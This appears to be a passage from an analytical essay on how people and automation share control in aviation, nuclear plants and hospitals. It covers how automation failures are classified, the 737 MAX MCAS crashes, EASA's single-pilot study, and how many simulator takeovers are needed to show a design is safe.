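The argument also applies to people, who have limits they don't recognise either. But people and machines tend to miss different things. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* predicts that each will always be able to notice things the other can't, so it recommends that they share the work. On this view, the limits of machines are a reason to coordinate well with them and don't show that we can't.

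### Spending the gains

Woods also argues that if a new system makes work easier or safer, managers and operators use the slack to do more, or to do it faster, and so end up as close to the limit as before.

De Winter and colleagues give several examples. When ships got radar in the middle of the twentieth century, they sailed faster. In simulators, people drove faster with cruise control that kept its distance from the car in front. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 kilometres an hour compared with 106 when they steered alone. Organisations can plan for the same behaviour. Hollnagel (2023) lists the targets of SESAR, a European programme to modernise air traffic control, which include three times the capacity, ten times the safety and half the cost. He asks whether anyone can achieve them all at once.

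In the invented airline example, the best automation cut losses from 10 to 6 aircraft per 100,000 flights. If the airline then doubled its flights, it would lose 12 aircraft in the time it used to lose 10, though each passenger would still be safer and more people would get to travel. The greater danger for coordination is that heavier traffic leaves less time to sort out a misunderstanding, so even an improved partnership may no longer be good enough for the task.

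People don't have to use up every gain, though. The researchers who found that drivers sped up with shared steering also tried a version whose guidance weakened above a certain speed, which prevented the speeding. A regulator can similarly limit traffic. Woods's claim about demand is a generalisation from how organisations have behaved so far. It is a good reason to expect disappointing results from a new design, but it doesn't limit what designers and regulators could achieve.

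### Taking the person out

Endsley's conundrum would no longer apply if people never had to take over from a machine, because they could not then do it badly. Norman pointed out that equipment that never failed would need neither an operator nor feedback.

Engineers already do this for some emergencies. Bainbridge thought that a plant whose failures develop within seconds must respond to them automatically. If no reliable automatic response was possible and the consequences of a failure were unacceptable, she thought people shouldn't build the plant. De Winter would like the same approach for driving, because so many people die when a driver is distracted or runs a red light.

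David Abbink, who argued the opposite side in their paper, replied that companies developing driverless cars had to suspend their tests during the Covid-19 pandemic because their test drivers couldn't come to work. His point was fair for cars in development, but it is weaker now that Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

Taking people out of a system also removes the rescues they would have made. In the airline example, removing people would increase losses unless failures became at least ten times rarer. *The ironies of human factors* makes the related point that engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as something to control, even though most of their own remedies work only because people adapt.

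The people who remain involved still have to coordinate with the machine, and some of them may find this harder than the operator did. A company might replace its drivers with remote supervisors who help when a car can't handle a situation. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 cars, and each needs two minutes of help an hour. She is normally busy for 40 minutes in every hour, but if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes. She also hasn't seen what led up to each problem, so she has even less of the background that Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get.

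Other work moves to maintenance staff. Bainbridge quotes a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues, who observed that even highly automated systems such as power grids need people to adjust, maintain and improve them. A technician who changes a sensor has to know how the automation will use the sensor's readings, although she may not be there when it acts on them.

Designers take on the most work, because they have to decide in advance what the machine should do, for people they may never meet and in situations they have to imagine. But they have more time than operators do. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure, so it can make sense to move decisions from the cockpit to the design office. Once designers find a mistake, they can also correct it in every machine.

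*ACME*, a presentation on the ironies of automation, warns that automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix. A design error is also present in every copy of the machine from the start. For instance, Boeing's optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS went into every 737 MAX.

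## What evidence would settle the question?

We can work out by reasoning that people will sometimes have to handle problems a machine can't, but we need evidence to know how often they will fail. Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence to trust.

### What each camp finds convincing

Defenders of the lumberjack effect rely mainly on controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature, such as the degree of automation, and keep everything else the same. If performance changes, the researchers know that feature caused it, but not whether the same thing would happen with a different task.

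In work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) used a simulated control room to compare automation that waited for the operator's consent with automation that acted unless the operator objected (*Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*). The more independent version led to faster responses on some tasks, but it also made some of the work feel more demanding, especially the simpler tasks. So even within one simulator, the effect of more automation depended on the task.

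Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that most existing data can guide the design of complex workplaces, and give more weight to studies of licensed crews in full-scope simulators. But real crews are hard to experiment on. Watkins and colleagues explain that operators can reach a good outcome by many routes, so two crews who start the same scenario may soon face different situations. In one of the commission's experiments, a former operator on the research team played the crew's senior operator to keep the sessions similar. This made the results easier to compare, but such an experiment can't measure how well a real senior operator notices that something is wrong, and that operator may be the person most likely to notice.

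Others prefer to count accidents. Records from real operations include fatigue and months of uneventful work that a simulator session leaves out, but it is hard to identify causes from them. In September 2026, the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that, over 18 years, these aircraft had accidents at about twice the rate of comparable Citations when a single pilot was flying.

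The gap in accident rates looks like good evidence for keeping the second pilot, but poor training or differences between the aircraft could explain some of it. The FAA found improper checks and falsified records in the exemption programme, and it had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard.

Regulators usually want proof that a new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one before they approve it. This protects passengers from being part of an experiment, but it also means regulators can reject a safer design because there isn't enough data about it. The proof also covers only the failures that somebody thought to examine, as Boeing's safety case for MCAS showed.

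### What counts as an automation failure?

Whichever evidence they prefer, researchers have to decide which events count as automation failures. In the dispute over the Halden data, Wickens and his co-authors (2020) objected that a stuck valve was a failure of the plant, not of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that a definition can be too narrow to cover important accidents or so broad that it explains little.

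They proposed a classification, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out in full. This is a simplified version:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A fault in the automation's own hardware, software or power supply | A power cut shuts down a computerised procedure system |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed but has bad information, conflicts with another system, or operates outside the conditions it was designed for | MCAS pushes the nose down because of a faulty vane |
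| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design makes the automation hard to understand or control | An A320 panel shows "-33" for two very different descents |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People use the automation wrongly, or their organisation prepares them badly | An untrained operator enters the wrong target |

Skraaning and Jamieson treat the first three classes as problems caused by automation and keep the last one separate.

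A systemic failure can involve two automatic devices, as in the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, cite it as a case of automatic systems interfering with each other. A faulty altimeter indicated that the Boeing 737 was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced power for landing. The autopilot used a different altimeter and kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. Each device responded correctly to the information it received, but together they slowed the aircraft until it stalled, and nine people died.

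Researchers who agree on the facts of an accident can still report different statistics if they define automation failure differently. If we count only elementary failures, neither 737 MAX crash involved an automation failure, because the software ran as Boeing had programmed it. Both crashes count if we also include systemic failures.

### Why a simple breakdown is a poor test

In most laboratory experiments on takeovers, the automation fails in a fairly simple way. It stops or gives a wrong answer, and the researchers measure how well people manage without it.

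If researchers tested MCAS by switching it off during a flight and watching the pilots, the pilots would almost certainly be fine, because the aircraft flies nearly normally without MCAS and they would rarely have needed it. The experiment would suggest that MCAS was harmless, even though the real danger was that it would keep operating.

People also have to respond differently to a systemic failure. If a screen goes blank, the operator knows which device has failed and can do the task by hand. The MAX crews first had to find and stop the automation that was causing the trouble.

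Van Paassen and colleagues describe how a person might have avoided MCAS's error. On both accident flights, the faulty vane indicated a high angle of attack from the start, yet the aircraft took off and climbed normally. Someone who could see that reading and knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was broken. Even the redesigned system, which activates only when five conditions are met, doesn't check whether the aircraft is flying as if close to a stall.

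How people respond may also depend on how intelligent they think the machine is. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and others in which teams used a simulated drone to take photographs. Each team had two participants and a supposedly autonomous teammate, secretly played by one of the experimenters' helpers.

When a display stopped showing location information, the participants worked around it by telling each other what they needed to know. When the "autonomous" teammate misunderstood a request, they either kept repeating it or gave up on the photograph and moved on. Some thought they must be at fault, because they expected an artificial intelligence to know the task better than they did.

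The two problems differed in more than what participants expected, and a misunderstanding may have been harder to work around than a broken display. Still, anyone who had tested only the broken display would have been far too optimistic about how the teams would handle a confused teammate.

### Objections to the classification

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article. One line of criticism was about who decides that something has failed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) pointed out that some of the article's classes of failure depend on judgements, such as whether a design is "overly complex", and that the company, a court and the public might judge differently.

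Chiou also worried about blame. The phrase "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology, and "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator and her training, but neither directs them to the managers who skipped a test or the regulator who allowed it. Chiou thought the classification could still be a useful checklist for people testing new systems, especially if one event could have several labels. Inadequate training, for example, might also be a sign that the interface is too hard to learn, and using both labels would give trainers and designers a reason to solve the problem together.

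Cooke agreed that systemic failures belong in the classification, but wanted researchers to study how the whole organisation responds to them. She describes one way of doing this, which looks for sudden changes in who is talking to whom. The measure is entropy, which is high when communication is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly a crew spreads its messages over its radio channels, where p is the share of messages on each channel. If the crew uses four channels equally, H is 2 bits. If everyone switches to one channel after an accident, H falls to 0. Researchers tried this measure in a simulated space mission with an asteroid strike and an astronaut who came loose from a tether. They can use it to find when a group reorganised and which parts were affected, but they also need to measure the outcome, because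 a group can reorganise badly.

Van Paassen and colleagues proposed sorting failures by how they arise instead of by their symptoms. Their four classes are basic faults, design faults, coordination failures and failures involving several systems. One of their examples of a design fault comes from the 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024. Designers had made the cockpit door open automatically if the cabin lost pressure, and when it opened, it blocked a lavatory door.

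How much a test can prove depends partly on whether the setting is closed or open. In a closed setting, designers can list nearly everything that might happen, while in an open one they can't. A lift is fairly closed because it moves in a protected shaft and stops only at certain floors. Street traffic is open. A few hundred well-chosen trials might cover most of what will ever happen to a lift, but the same number in traffic would leave out a great deal.

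*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface shows people, whether the automation has broken down or is working as designed. This is sensible advice for designers, because a crew needs to understand the aircraft's behaviour in either case. It is harder to justify for researchers, who need to test the two cases separately to find out whether a good interface helps in both.

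### The small-reactor experiments at Halden

Skraaning and his colleagues at Halden have planned experiments on systemic failures in control rooms for small modular reactors, which are expected to have more automation and fewer staff than today's nuclear plants. In *Addressing Work Design in Future Operations of Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh (2024) examined one concept in which three operators would run up to 12 reactors.

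The planned experiments use a compact simulator of a single small reactor, and each operator works alone. In a typical scenario, the automation fails to detect a fault in the plant and keeps working toward its set goal, compensating for the fault and so hiding it from the operator. Two automatic systems might also work against each other. The researchers want to measure how such failures affect people and find out what would help.

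The programme runs to 2026. Skraaning described its purpose and methods in October 2024 but gave no results, and the team does not seem to have published any since.

These experiments should be more informative about accidents like the MAX crashes than another test with a blank screen. They still may not settle the argument with Wickens, because someone who uses the narrow definition could object again that the automation itself hadn't failed. Because the operators work alone, the experiments also can't show how often a colleague would have noticed the fault.

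A short simulator session cannot reproduce years of watching a reactor run automatically. Reegård and colleagues expect operators in the 12-reactor concept to use a narrower range of skills and get less support from coworkers. They acknowledge that their simulators can test only short-term effects, and that measuring long-term effects would require following operators in real plants. Nobody can do that until the plants have run for some time.

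### Testing people and AI together

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, 2025) proposes two minimum requirements for developers. Developers should measure how people and the AI perform together, and they should do so on cases ranging from those where the AI does well to those where it is badly misleading.

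The first requirement addresses Woods's old complaint about testing the computer without its user. The second is needed because a good average on typical cases can hide what happens when the software is wrong.

Morey and his colleagues tried this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The participants rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about each patient in ten historical cases. A good rating was high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for those who didn't. Everyone saw the patients' vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, the AI's annotations on the data, both, or neither.

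The AI's most accurate predictions improved participants' performance by about 50–60%, while its most misleading ones made performance worse by more than 100%. The annotations did not protect people from a bad prediction, even when the annotated data didn't support it.

The result fits the transparency experiments, in which a fuller display often helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. It also shows why the mixture of cases matters, because if the researchers had tested only the easier cases, they could have reported only a large benefit.

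The study has limits as a guide to hospitals. Nearly all the participants were students, and they couldn't walk over to the patient, ask a colleague or check again ten minutes later. The study had 462 participants but only ten patients, so it is much better evidence of how people vary than of how cases vary. A hospital also couldn't use the study alone to decide whether to install the software, because that depends on how often the predictions are misleading in ordinary use. Developers would need to combine this kind of test with records of how often each kind of case occurs.

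Finding misleading cases is also difficult. With historical patients, researchers know who had an emergency, so they can identify the predictions that were wrong. For a reactor that nobody has built, they have to imagine the cases. Skraaning and Jamieson's classification could be most useful here, since a tester could try to construct an example of each systemic failure it lists.

### Flying with one pilot awake

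Aviation provides a recent example of what happens when the burden of proof falls on the new design. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, which is usually called extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long flights. Later, airliners might have only one pilot for the whole flight.

Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots. Existing rules let one of them nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest periods would last about two and a half hours. In its rulemaking plan, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the present one.

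EASA commissioned a study to find out whether airliners could fly as safely with one pilot at the controls as with two. The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier studies and ran two simulator experiments, one for the Airbus A320 and one for the A350. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

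Several of their reasons concern work that a second pilot does without any special equipment:

- **Noticing that a colleague is ill.** In an earlier simulation, a second pilot took an average of 90 seconds to detect that the other was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that was as reliable, especially when the signs were subtle. A colleague can notice sweating or an odd command, then ask a question.

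- **Checking decisions.** A pilot in one experiment chose the wrong airport to divert to during a medical emergency, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot came back. The study found no technical or procedural replacement for this kind of cross-check.

- **Being ready to help.** People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Most participants in one experiment had trouble following a rule that the woken pilot should wait before getting involved, and several thought the rule was unrealistic in an emergency.

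Some results favoured the new arrangement. Crews handled a simulated engine fire as well during the single-pilot period as at other times, and the pilot who stayed awake did not find the workload uncomfortable. But crews said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the resting pilot had not been following the flight. The crews had no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a better handover might help.

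The researchers concluded that they couldn't show the new arrangement was safe enough, not that it was dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of several of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they couldn't judge those systems. If opponents had instead been required to prove that the arrangement was less safe, the same evidence would probably have been too weak for them as well.

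EASA accepted the conclusion and now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and use it with two pilots first. It will consider smaller crews only if data from normal two-pilot flights show that the new equipment makes flying safer. EASA is also preparing for more AI on the flight deck. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* in September that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for each area of aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

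Trying the equipment with two pilots is cautious, but if the second pilot catches its mistakes, a good safety record doesn't show what would happen without her. Airlines could partly address this by recording what the equipment would have done, including whether it detected that one pilot was ill before the other pilot did. But pilots rarely become incapacitated, so useful cases would accumulate slowly.

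### How many takeovers would be enough?

The two simulator experiments in the EASA study were meant to identify possible problems. EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* explains that there were too few participants to measure how often things go wrong. Almost every experiment with professional crews has the same limitation.

Suppose we want 95% confidence that crews fail in fewer than 1% of takeovers. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent takeovers would be 0.99ⁿ. We need enough takeovers to bring that chance down to 5%:

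0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 takeovers without a single failure. If one crew fails, we need 473. The same calculation shows how little a perfect result in a small experiment can rule out:

| Takeovers, all successful | Failure rate we can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | Above 31% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

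Even if all eight crews in a Halden-sized experiment recovered perfectly, the true failure rate could be nearly one in three.

A small experiment can give convincing evidence that a design is bad, but showing that a design is good takes hundreds of trials. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment on the Strasbourg descent, ten of the 12 pilots crashed or took over too late. Twelve pilots is a small sample, but a result that bad would have been very unlikely if the true failure rate had been below half. Someone who reads only small experiments will therefore tend to see the problems proved and the solutions left in doubt, even if some of the solutions work.

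After one or two unexpected failures, a crew starts looking for the next one, and the experiment no longer measures how it responds to surprise. Researchers therefore can't get 299 takeovers by testing eight crews 38 times each. If each crew can be surprised twice, they need 150 crews, almost 19 times as many as in the Halden experiment. They would actually need even more, because a crew that does well once is likely to do well again, so its two takeovers aren't independent.

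Comparing two arrangements requires even more takeovers. Suppose two-pilot crews fail in 1% of takeovers, and a regulator wants to rule out a failure rate of 2% or more under a new arrangement. Even if the new arrangement is exactly as good as the old one, the regulator would need about 1,200 takeovers under each to have an 80% chance of ruling that out, by a standard calculation.

A 1% failure rate in takeovers may be too high. If crews have to take over on one flight in 1,000 and every failed takeover destroys the aircraft, that rate means one loss in 100,000 flights, which is far worse than airlines' record today.

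Routine training could provide larger samples. Airline pilots already return to the simulator regularly, so a large airline could put one unexpected failure into an ordinary session and collect several hundred takeovers within a year. The US nuclear regulator already draws on a database of licensed operators' performance in training scenarios. But pilots expect trouble in a simulator. They also tell their colleagues about it afterwards, so instructors would have to keep changing the failure, and 300 takeovers spread over 30 failures would provide only ten examples of each.

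Researchers can also learn more from each takeover by measuring how many seconds or feet of altitude the crew had left, instead of recording only success or failure. They would then need far fewer trials to show whether one design gives crews more margin than another. The measurements wouldn't show how often crews would run out of margin, because the rare worst takeovers may have different causes from ordinary slow ones.

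### What would count against each position

Both sides could use these methods to say in advance what would change their minds. No experiment can refute the claim that every machine has some limit it won't detect, because a machine that passed every test might still fail the next one. The claim that matters in practice is that people get worse at recovering from machIne failures as machines become more reliable, whatever designers do. That claim would be seriously weakened if several hundred professional crews, after months of working with highly reliable automation, recovered from unexpected failures as often as crews used to less reliable automation. Both groups would have to face the same failures, including systemic ones. The task would also need to be more open-ended than avoiding the ground, or the result would add little to what Auto GCAS has already shown.

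People who think better design can close the gap have an easier position to defend, since they can always blame a bad result on a bad design. To make their claim testable, they would have to specify a design they consider good, the failures it should handle, and the recovery rate they expect. If well-funded teams did this for several systems and crews kept missing the misleading cases, the claim would become hard to believe. The nurse study is weak evidence against it. The annotations were a reasonable attempt to help and didn't prevent the harm, but nobody had spent years refining them with experienced nurses.

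The argument over the lumberjack effect should be the easiest to settle, because the two sides predict different results from the same experiment. Licensed crews would work with several degrees of automation, and the automation would sometimes fail. If crews recovered clearly worse with more automation, Jamieson and Skraaning would have to give up their suspicion that the effect is trivial outside the laboratory. If a large enough experiment ruled out any decline that mattered for safety, Wickens and his colleagues would have to limit their model to simpler work. The two sides would first need to agree on how large a decline matters and what counts as a failure.

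Those who would rather remove the person should change their minds if more people die with unattended systems than with supervised ones doing the same work in the same conditions. The comparison would have to include accidents that remote supervisors or maintenance staff helped to cause. Regulators would have less reason to require a second pilot if a monitoring system noticed subtle illness and caught bad decisions at least as well as a human colleague, in enough cases to rule out luck.
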